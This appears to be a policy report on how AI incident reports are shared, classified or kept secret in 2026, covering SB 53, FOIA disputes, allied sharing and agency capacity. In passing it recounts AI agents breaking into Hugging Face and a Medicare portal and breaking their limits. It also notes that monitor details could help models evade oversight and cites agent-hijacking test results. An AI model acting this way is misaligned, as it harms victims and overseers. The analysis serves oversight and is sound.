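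The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recommends using both classified and unclassified channels to warn developers about foreign spies. It suggests copying an existing programme that gives classified threat briefings to infrastructure companies. Such briefings are sensible for explaining a long-running threat, but an urgent technical warning should be unclassified whenever possible, because most of the people who need to act on it lack security clearances.

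A state official who sends an incident report to the federal government has no automatic right to read the classified analysis that agencies produce from it. A 2010 executive order sets the rules for access. Governors can receive classified information without a background investigation if they sign a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the information, but this exemption does not cover their staff. Other officials need a federal sponsor, often the Department of Homeland Security. They normally get access up to Secret, though a sponsor can request a higher level for someone with a demonstrated need.

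In California, the obvious candidates for security clearances are the director of Cal OES and a few managers and analysts at its cybersecurity centre, who already work with FBI and Homeland Security staff. New York's new office should ask for clearance sponsorship before the state's law takes effect in January. A clearance would still not let a state's lawyers use a classified assessment in a lawsuit against a developer, so they would have to build their case from the company's own records.

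Academics and independent evaluators usually have no sponsor for a security clearance, and a request from a journalist or safety group does not establish a need to know. Outside researchers can still study the company's original evidence if the company allows it. The evaluation organisation METR could publish its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August because the investigation did not depend on classified intelligence. A developer that wants independent scrutiny should therefore keep its own complete unclassified account rather than rely on getting one back from the government.

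Executive Order 13526 has an emergency exception that covers all of these people. An agency head or a designee can disclose classified information to someone without a clearance when that is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must disclose as little as it can to as few people as it can, and the information stays classified. If thieves were using a stolen model to attack a city's water supply, the exception could let the NSA brief the utility's engineers within hours. It would be harder to apply to a theft with no known victim.

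The Super Intelligence Force could reduce these problems or make them worse. Its chair and the designer of its reporting system come from ODNI and the Defense Department, which do much of their work on classified networks. If developers' reports went straight onto such a network, uncleared specialists at CAISSI or CISA might have trouble reading them, even though the reports were never classified. An unclassified system that copied reports to a classified network would avoid this.

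### Senator Warner and the Mythos tests

An AI test on classified systems became a public controversy in June 2026, and outsiders still cannot establish what happened. Anthropic had restricted who could use its Mythos model because it is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the model had needed only hours, not weeks, to break into "almost all of our classified systems". Warner named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, as the source of the claim.

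The hearing was a poor place to check the claim. It was an open session of the Senate Banking Committee about AI and the economy. The four witnesses listed on the committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) page came from a trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now research institute, and none represented the NSA or Anthropic.

Warner had spoken in similar terms in April, when Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* quoted the senator on the tool's ability "to literally break into almost any of our most secure systems". The June claim was much stronger because Warner was describing something the model had actually done.

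*The Economist* quoted the June remark, and social media users then claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach. There had been no outside attack. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was referring to an internal test and arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out that caveat.

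The closest thing to confirmation came on 23 June. In *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, an unnamed US official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive government systems. Mythos identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

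The two accounts differ on the most important point, since Warner described a break-in and the official described finding flaws. It is fairly safe to conclude that a test took place and that Mythos found real weaknesses quickly. Nobody has publicly established how many systems the agencies tested, what access Mythos started with, how much human testers helped, or whether Mythos got inside any system.

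The NSA had a legitimate reason to keep quiet. Officials may classify information about weaknesses in government systems, and even a correction such as "it was only three systems" could help an attacker. A senator's public remark would not change that, because under Executive Order 13526 an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information.

But the agency could probably release more without identifying any flaws. An unclassified summary could state whether the model started with an insider's access and whether it completed any break-ins unaided. Legislators considering mandatory tests would learn much more from that than from a colleague's paraphrase. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators also questioned the administration's opaque standards for judging models' security risks, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump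 Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

### Exchange with allies

The closest US intelligence partners are Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes. American agencies can give them classified information under existing directives or with the consent of the agency that produced it. Markings on a document show whether foreign partners may see it. Nextgov's *New NSA director pushes for more intel-sharing with allies in internal meeting* (2026) reported in March that the director, General Rudd, wants more sharing with allies and had raised it with NSA and Cyber Command staff.

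These links could have helped with OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. The Australian Signals Directorate heard of the break-in about a month after OpenAI documented it. If OpenAI had told the NSA in August, the NSA could have called its Australian counterpart directly. The information need not have been classified at any point, since it came from OpenAI's own records.

The Five Eyes cyber agencies also publish joint advice. On 30 April, the NSA (2026) announced guidance on adopting AI agents, produced with CISA and the cyber agencies of the other four countries. It covers agents that have too much access to systems, deceive, or meet the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose. It recommends introducing agents gradually and keeping humans in charge of them. Such guidance helps the agencies describe an incident in the same terms, but it does not oblige any of them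 to pass on a report.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offers a more technical channel. It and its US counterpart agreed in 2024 to share information about models' capabilities and risks. In April, Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts had access to Mythos through the institute. British experts with access to the same model as their US counterparts could help reproduce a failure that an American developer had reported.

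That access can also be interrupted for reasons unrelated to classification. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its newest models. Anthropic suspended the models for every customer to comply, and Straight Arrow reported that the British institute was among those cut off. The models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). If a serious incident had occurred in those weeks, British testers might have been unable to examine the model involved.

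The European Union may soon have information about incidents at American AI developers that the US government lacks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. A voluntary code of practice that supports the act gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights. An American developer following the code might therefore have to tell the AI Office about a theft that it could lawfully keep from the FBI.

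Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the act as a way to bring such information back. It allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena argue that the cost of setting this up would be small compared with the security benefit.

An eligible American recipient is hard to find because Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act provides for exchanging confidential information with "regulatory authorities", and the United States has no regulator for frontier AI. CAISI, the FBI and the NSA do not regulate developers. One of the regulators proposed in Congress would fit the wording much better. No agreement between the European Commission and a US agency for such exchanges appears to be public.

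Information that the European Commission shares in confidence could also become classified when it reaches the US government. Executive Order 13526 treats information from foreign governments as its own category and presumes that its unauthorised disclosure would damage national security. An American developer's report to the AI Office could therefore be classified in Washington while the developer still held an unclassified original. The order allows lighter handling where the foreign partner's own rules are less strict, including access for people who need the information but have no clearance. An agreement with the Commission should provide for this lighter handling from the start, so that CISA can discuss a theft with the company that reported it.

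## Does secrecy defeat the purpose of transparency laws?

Secrecy defeats part of the purpose of transparency laws, because the public can read how a developer plans to handle an incident but not what the developer told the state when one happened. Some details should stay secret for weeks or months, and a few for longer. Never telling the public that a serious incident took place is much harder to justify.

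### What the public gets in California

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented SB 53 as a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement" for the largest AI companies. The bill drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that Governor Newsom had requested. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found that the industry was opaque in key areas and named sharing information with the public as one of the main remedies. They treated reports of harmful events separately, as a way for governments to monitor what models do in practice and find gaps in regulators' powers.

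The California Legislature kept this distinction. It found that transparency builds public trust, but said it required incident reports so that the government could monitor threats and respond. Keeping the reports confidential is consistent with that reason, but fits badly with another of the Legislature's findings, that mandatory reporting is necessary to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. Cal OES repeats that finding on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, beside the link to the portal where developers submit their reports confidentially.

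| Document | Who can read it | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework of a large developer | Anyone | Passages the company redacts |
| Transparency report on a newly released model | Anyone | Passages the company redacts |
| Critical safety incident report | Cal OES, and any officials it chooses to share the report with | The whole report |
| Summary of risks from internal use | State personnel who need to know | The whole summary |
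| Annual summary of incidents | The Legislature and the Governor, and probably the public | Company names and sensitive details |

A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. A reader might learn, for example, that a developer had redacted its methods for protecting model weights. But the developer doesn't have to file the full text with the state, so no official routinely checks whether the redactions were justified.

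Transparency reports are due only when a developer releases a model. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so the public had no right to a report on it.

Cal OES must produce its first annual summary by 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires the office to send it to the Legislature and the Governor but does not expressly require publication. California's register of official reports has a space for a link to each summary, which suggests that the public will be able to read it. CalMatters points out that the public still won't know which models were involved, because the summary will be anonymised.

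The first summary may contain very little. It covers only critical safety incidents Cal OES has reviewed, and the office decided the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. If the summary listed no incidents, readers could not tell whether developers had been careful, had failed to report, or had only had incidents the law doesn't cover. If it listed one or two, readers might identify the companies from news stories, and Cal OES might remove more detail to prevent that.

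The narrow definition in California's law keeps more information from the public than the confidentiality clause does, so publishing every incident report would not solve this problem. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers the law's failure to cover the OpenAI breach a mistake.

When a report does qualify, it is exempt from public records law, so Cal OES does not have to release it. The exemption does not expressly forbid the office to publish the report, but the public is not on the list of people with whom officials may share it. If the office forwards a report to the FBI or the NSA, even the state may never learn what those agencies concluded, because their analysis may be classified.

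### The case for secrecy

A detailed incident report can show criminals how to cause the next incident. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory on 6 July. If OpenAI had published the details that day, hackers could have attacked other companies using the software before JFrog had time to fix the flaw. Jailbreaks can be harder to deal with, because a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards may also work on a competitor's model. A precise account of how a monitoring system caught an agent could also help a later model avoid the same system, because developers train models on public text.

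Publicity can also spoil an investigation. Anthropic waited about two months before announcing the espionage campaign it found in 2025. An immediate announcement would have alerted the hackers, giving them a chance to delete their records and move to new servers. Publicity could also alert a suspected insider who doesn't yet know that the FBI is watching. If the government learned who was responsible by intercepting messages, naming them publicly could reveal the interception.

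Protecting trade secrets is a more self-interested reason for secrecy, but still a valid one. A full explanation of why an agent escaped might describe how the developer trains its models, what it rewards them for and how it tests unreleased ones. Competitors, including companies in China that already try to copy American models, would read those details closely.

The last argument is that companies will be less candid if their reports may become public. Hoefer observes that a good report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those facts help other people prevent a repeat, but they are just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. If engineers expect a report to appear in the press, they will let the lawyers write it. Arnold and Llerena add that, under a mostly voluntary system, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than less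 cooperative ones. A cautious lawyer could point to OpenAI, which published far more about its failures than the law clearly required, and which California sued in November.

These arguments for secrecy are strong, but most weaken with time. JFrog can fix its software, the FBI can make its arrests, and a developer's unreleased model becomes an old product within a year or so. An intelligence source may need protection for decades, but a developer can usually describe what happened on its own network without revealing one. Candour does need lasting protection, but that can cover staff opinions and internal analysis without covering the basic fact that AI agents broke into someone else's servers.

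### The case for openness

The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence that outsiders can help. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena described academics, sceptics and employees of rival developers analysing the public facts online. These people raised many of the questions that OpenAI's summary left open. Arnold and Llerena thought further investigation would go substantially better because the discussion had happened in public.

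Many of the answers about the incident came on 26 August, roughly six weeks after it, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a non-partisan legal group over federal secrecy about AI, cites this response as a model of how the field learns from a failure.

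METR and Redwood could not have done this work from public information. OpenAI invited them and gave them private records, and they published what they found. The episode supports giving independent investigators access and letting them publish more than putting every raw report online. But OpenAI gave this access voluntarily, and a company that expected an embarrassing result could have withheld the transcripts. No state incident-reporting law would have required it to share them with outsiders.

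Victims need information more urgently. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state but not to the organisation that their model harmed, so a developer could comply while the victim remained unaware. A private call is often enough. The Philadelphia police, for example, needed to know about Anthropic's false tip, but the public did not need to know at the same time. A public warning becomes necessary when nobody can list the victims, such as when thousands of companies use a flawed product. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn the public and vulnerable companies in such cases.

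Secrecy also makes it easier to hide failures, including the government's. An Australian minister tabled OpenAI's emails about the Medicare breach in parliament, which is how the public learned that the company's message had gone unnoticed in an inbox. The emails embarrassed both the company and the agency. In the United States, an agency that overlooked a similar warning could withhold much of the file under exemptions meant for trade secrets, cyber threats or classified information. Some of the pages might properly qualify, but outsiders would have trouble telling which.

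A confidential report to the California or federal government does not help others who rely on incident records. Hoefer mentions insurers, who want to know which controls reduce risk, and standards bodies, which need evidence about which precautions work. Protect Democracy notes that two leading developers are reportedly preparing very large share sales, which gives investors an interest in these records too.

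### The federal government's own secrecy

The Trump administration has demanded more openness from AI companies than it has shown about its dealings with them. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised. Until then, CAISI had been one of the few public sources of government findings on what these models can do.

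The executive order called for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Developers would give the government up to 30 days of early access, and selected "trusted partners" could then use the models before the general public. Classified benchmarks would determine which models the framework covered, but Protect Democracy points out that the order did not designate the framework itself as classified.

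The administration finished the framework by early August and kept it private. A White House official conceded that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which organisations would be trusted partners, or whether foreign governments could qualify.

Even the companies involved had trouble finding out what they were supposed to do. In September Axios reported that the White House had shown them the final text at a meeting but had not let anyone scan or photograph it, so they were essentially relying on memory. Sources said they still didn't know how to begin the process, who would review their models or exactly which models counted.

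Critics with different politics objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that the secrecy was contrary to the rule of law. Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, argued that Congress can't oversee rules it hasn't seen, courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and excluded companies can't find out why they were excluded. It also argued that independent evaluators trying to prevent another Hugging Face breach could not tell whether the government was testing for the same behaviour.

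Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them, despite an agreement that the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal covered 30 records with a total of 60 pages, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes from the government's own index:

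- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government says it is exempt because of national security, the 2015 information-sharing act and the confidentiality of official deliberations.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order is the only record that the government cites on its legal authority for the framework. It withheld this one as confidential advice and deliberation.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails to AI developers, identify trusted partners. The government says it derived these names from confidential customer lists.

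The refusal is easiest to defend for the names of the trusted partners. Disclosing which organisations have early access to a powerful hacking tool would give foreign spies a list of targets, and the developers may have promised their customers confidentiality.

The national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applies only to properly classified information, and in August an official said the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, since the executive order on classification allows it to classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part. If so, the government should be able to explain what changed.

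The government's use of the 2015 act is just as doubtful. The act exempts cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government, and a set of rules that officials wrote for testing models does not appear to be either. If a court accepted such a broad reading, agencies could use the same clause to withhold almost anything connected with an incident, including evidence of their own delays. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

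Three weeks before the refusal, the Super Intelligence Force had taken a very different position on corporate secrecy. In a statement on the visa applications and the false police tip, its leaders told Anthropic that they expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". They also told all developers to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and repair any damage. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full statement.

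The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because one concerns what companies disclose about their failures and the other what the government discloses about its rules. But together they let the public criticise a developer without being able to judge whether officials had asked it to take the right precautions.

The force's demand for immediate and full publicity also shows the limits of a simple rule in favour of openness. Such publicity may suit an unfinished visa application, but it would be a mistake after a theft of model weights because it would warn the thieves. The force made no exception for live investigations or unrepaired flaws, and did not explain what "full" meant. Anthropic published its own report the same day without going into detail about the other government agencies involved. A State Department official supplied the number of visa applications.

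### Users' data at the FBI and the NSA

Civil-liberties groups worry more about the personal data that secret sharing can give the government than about the information it keeps from the public. In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the information-sharing act because it would let companies give personal data to agencies without a warrant. Senator Ron Wyden said that such a law without adequate privacy protections would be "a surveillance bill by another name".

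The objection is stronger when the company is an AI developer, because the evidence of misuse is often a conversation with a chatbot, and people discuss their illnesses, debts and politics with chatbots. An internet address or a sample of malware usually reveals little about anyone's private life. Students and security professionals also have legitimate reasons to ask how to break into computers, and a developer might mistake one of them for a hacker and include the conversation in a report to the FBI. The agencies can use what they receive to investigate several kinds of crime, not just to protect networks. Because the sharing is confidential, the user would probably never know about it and so could not complain.

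Supporters of sharing reply that the law limits what data can be passed on at each step. After a company has removed unrelated personal information, federal agencies must check for it again before sharing an indicator further. Guidelines under the 2015 act limit how long agencies can keep personal information, require them to destroy what they don't need, and provide for sanctions against officials who break the rules. Agencies must also have procedures for notifying Americans whose information they shared in violation of the act. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the agencies had met the act's privacy requirements.

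That answer is good for ordinary cyber threat data but less convincing for chatbot conversations. The rules are designed for files that contain a little personal information, which staff can delete without losing the evidence. A long conversation may be personal from beginning to end. Companies also have to remove only what they "know" is unrelated, which gives them little reason to read carefully before sending. The 2018 audit came before chatbots were in wide use, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards work for these conversations.

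The objection applies mainly to misuse, because control incidents seldom involve a customer's conversations. Most of the new reporting rules under discussion would therefore add little to surveillance if they covered only the developer's own conduct. When reporting misuse, a developer could send only the relevant extracts of conversations. Developers could also publish how many users' records they voluntarily give to agencies, as many technology companies already do for official requests. This would show the public how much is shared without identifying a suspect.

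### Possible compromises

Two versions of a report would let the public learn that an incident had happened while officials received the details. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA similarly treats government notification and public information sharing as separate tasks. Arnold and Llerena propose splitting a report by time. A developer would send a simple notice when a fuller report would interfere with its response, then complete the report after the incident or when officials ask. The simple notice would leave out early details, which investigators may want most.

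A public version could also falsely reassure readers, as OpenAI's first announcement of the Hugging Face attack showed. A short, clearly provisional notice would help, stating the date, the type of incident, whether it had affected outsiders and whether it was over. SB 53's rule on redactions could apply to later versions, so that readers would know what kind of information was missing.

Delayed publication would suit information that becomes less sensitive over time. Delays are already familiar in software security, where Google's Project Zero team normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The securities rule on cyber incidents also allows a delay for national security. A state could publish each incident report after, say, six months unless an official gave written reasons for waiting longer. The public would lose the chance to react at the time, and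 officials might extend the delay out of habit. Even so, a fixed date would require the people who wanted continued secrecy to justify it.

Anonymised totals expose companies the least. Arnold and Llerena favour allowing them because governments can then collect information without punishing a developer for finding a problem. They suit near-misses, where the pattern matters more than which company was involved. Using them for serious incidents sacrifices accountability, since customers and investors can't tell a careful company from a careless one. They also work best with many developers, and there are only a handful at the frontier.

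Private briefings for legislators could preserve more detail. Arnold and Llerena want states to share reports with governors and legislatures to help them write better laws. SB 53 permits this sharing but does not require it. But CalMatters notes that even legislators may receive redacted copies. Voters would also have to trust conclusions they cannot check. When Senator Warner claimed that Mythos had broken into classified systems, for example, the public heard a dramatic paraphrase and had no document to compare it with.

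An independent investigation would give the public the most reliable account. In a letter of 30 July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for a thorough investigation of the Hugging Face breach with support from independent auditors. It wanted the findings to inform transparency rules for companies' internal testing and incidents. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had already gone further in 2016, when he proposed a permanent National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

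The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but doesn't regulate airlines. It normally publishes preliminary facts within weeks and a full report a year or more later. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which protects candour without hiding the conclusions. A similar board for AI could examine confidential logs, decide what was safe to publish, and criticise federal agencies as well as developers.

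The Biden administration's Cyber Safety Review Board is a discouraging precedent for a similar board on AI incidents. In 2024 it reported that avoidable errors by Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read US officials' email. But it could not compel evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. An AI board would need a statute, subpoena powers and some protection from a president who disliked its work. Developers would have to show outsiders their trade secrets, and the public would wait months for answers. The board could handle only a few cases a year, so it makes most sense for the most serious incidents. For the others, a short public notice and a delayed report make more sense.

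## Can the agencies use what they receive?

Federal agencies can make good use of the technical traces of an attack, such as a server address or a malware sample, but they are less prepared to use a long account of why an AI agent misbehaved. CISA has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025, and CAISI, which knows the models best, gets $10 million a year.

### A decade of sharing threat data

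Little is public about what agencies have done with reports of AI incidents. The closest comparison with a long record is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which CISA created in 2016 under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Participants send cyber threat indicators in a standard machine-readable format, and AIS distributes them to other participants for free.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviews this work every two years. The latest review, DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), drew these figures from CISA's own data:

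| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

One or two contributors account for most of the swings. A federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped in 2022. According to FedScoop, CISA said the agency stopped because it had "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system to AIS. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity company that joined in March and passed on its customers' data. It supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal collection. Without it, the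 total for 2024 would have been below 2.3 million.

Even when AIS was growing, many of its indicators were of little use. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA made limited progress in improving their quality in 2019 and 2020. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the finding that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". Agencies and companies told the inspectors that most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. An internet address alone, for example, could belong to a foreign spy service or to a family whose router someone has hijacked.

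The companies that inspectors interviewed for the 2025 review were more positive, calling AIS useful and effective in protecting their systems. But the inspectors had asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, all private companies. Satisfied users may have been more likely to reply, and it is not encouraging that none of the 25 federal bodies did.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also assessed the 2015 act favourably, concluding in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that policies under it had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that before the act, organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information. Given that low baseline, the act may have made sharing much easier without giving the government or companies enough to stop many attacks.

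### How far the comparison carries over

AIS handles millions of short, machine-readable items, whereas serious AI incidents are few and the evidence is long and technical. If a developer reported a theft of model weights, AIS could relay the thieves' server addresses within minutes. But it would not help with the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research studied after the Hugging Face attack. Specialists have to work through material like that, and they may need the model itself to reproduce what happened.

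Missing context, one of AIS's problems, is easier to fix when there are few reports. An analyst who receives a few serious reports a month can phone the developer and ask for the details.

Dependence on a few contributors, however, would be worse, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. If one of them stopped volunteering information after a quarrel with the administration, the government could lose much of its information about the problem at once, as AIS did in 2022.

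Developers will also want to know what came of their reports. In *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*, Starks (2026) reported that Brett Leatherman, who runs the bureau's cyber division, said companies share too little and misunderstand what the FBI does with their data, which it uses to help victims as well as to investigate. The bureau could correct that impression by telling each developer, as far as secrecy allows, whether its report led to a warning, an arrest or nothing.

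### CISA's missing staff

Nearly 1,000 CISA employees have left or lost their jobs since President Trump returned to office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Nick Andersen, the acting director, planned to hire 300 people to fill the gaps. By 9 September 2026, about 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Andersen was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff, the people a developer would most need after a break-in.

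CISA has been recruiting while the administration asks Congress to shrink it. Senator Elissa Slotkin put the budget cuts so far at $385 million (Gooding, 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*). The White House's proposal for the 2027 fiscal year would cut more than $700 million and nearly 900 more posts, Greig reports.

CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, appeared before a Senate committee on 19 November and described the agency as "effectively the cybersecurity version of the 911 system" (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He promised to report back on the gaps left by the cuts but would not say CISA needed more money. Senators Ron Wyden and Thom Tillis planned to place holds on his nomination, which can delay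 a vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

Evidence of how the cuts affect CISA's response to incidents is mostly anecdotal. Industry leaders and local officials told one senator of "reduced responsiveness and support". In August, House Democrats asked GAO to investigate, and GAO was still deciding whether to accept.

Even with a shortage of staff, CISA would almost certainly find a team to respond to a theft from a leading developer. The shortage is more likely to matter when a report looks routine. OpenAI's agents took down the Artifactory service on 5 July 2026, the Sunday of a holiday weekend. If OpenAI had reported that to CISA, a duty officer would have had to recognize why an outage in one company's internal software deserved attention before Monday.

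### Who understands AI agents?

CISA and the FBI know a lot about human intruders, and much of that knowledge applies to an AI agent that steals passwords and moves through a network. Their analysts can trace what the agent did. It takes different skills to work out why it did so, whether other models would do the same, and whether the developer's fix will keep working.

CAISI has some of those skills. In January 2025, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it published tests of how easily attackers could hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, and new attacks devised for the tests raised that to 81%. This work prepares CAISI well to investigate a hijacked agent, but less directly to investigate one that breaks its limits unprompted.

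The centre is very small for the job. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2026 fiscal year, less than the $12 million a year that CISA spends running AIS. Britain spends about eight times as much on its counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

A House committee voted unanimously in June to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. That cap may limit the centre as much as its budget does, because investigating a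 misbehaving model depends on a few people with rare expertise.

The centre's unstable leadership is another weakness. The administration dismissed one director in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported the resignation on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Arvind Raman has since run the centre while also directing its parent institute, NIST.

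By November some CAISI officials were also reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News quotes critics who fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others expect the closer ties to bring it more prominence and money. After an incident, this connection could get a warning out faster, but it would also give political staff an early chance to soften an awkward conclusion about a favoured company.

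Most of the remaining expertise is outside the federal government, at the developers, METR, Redwood, and Britain's AI Security Institute. The developers also hold the logs. An agency without in-house specialists would largely have to trust a developer's explanation of its own failure.

### Can the agencies keep the reports safe?

A developer has good reason to ask where an agency will store its report, because an account of how thieves stole a model also shows others how to steal one. In 2026 intruders breached FBI systems and an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and ODNI. In October a hacktivist group claimed responsibility for obtaining Homeland Security personnel records, Nextgov reported.

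An earlier breach at CISA comes closest to what a developer should fear. In January 2024 a hacker got into the agency's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, where chemical plants submitted their security plans and descriptions of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hacker had copied the files, but warned the plants that the hacker might have seen them. The plants had submitted this information to improve their security, and many were legally required to.

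Classification would not solve this, because a company's report normally stays unclassified and would probably be stored on a system like the one at the CIA and ODNI.

Developers and agencies can reduce the risk by choosing carefully what they send and when. Developers should send server addresses and malware at once, because agencies need them to find the attackers, who already know them. A description of an unfixed vulnerability can often wait until the developer has fixed it, unless other companies have the same vulnerability. Investigators could read original transcripts and details of how a monitoring system works at the developer's offices, and take away only their notes. That makes the evidence harder to steal from the government but leaves the developer in control of it, so the agreement should forbid the developer to delete anything.

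Poor security can also directly reduce sharing. Even a federal partner left AIS in 2022, giving security as its reason.

### One event, many forms

A single theft could create several reporting duties. Suppose someone steals a model that a publicly traded developer had adapted for the military under a standard defence contract. The developer would have to tell the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovering the theft, and investors within four business days of deciding that the theft was material. Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, the developer will probably also have to tell CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that the theft happened.

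These deadlines run from different moments, so lawyers and engineers must work out several starting times while intruders may still be in the network. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, quotes a September 2023 Homeland Security report that counted 13 separate forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents. The count leaves out state and foreign rules. Of the 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements, only three accepted another agency's form.

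Companies in other industries already find this burdensome. *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) says representatives of three infrastructure sectors told GAO that conflicting and redundant rules made their work much more difficult. These sectors have an interest in lighter regulation, but the number of forms supports their complaint.

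The overlap also creates work for agencies. If CISA, the FBI and the White House each receive a different account of the same control incident, someone has to work out that all three describe one incident. The developer's understanding may also change between reports, so two honest reports can contradict each other.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). This may reduce duplicate reporting of break-ins, but it would do little for control incidents, most of which the draft rule leaves out.

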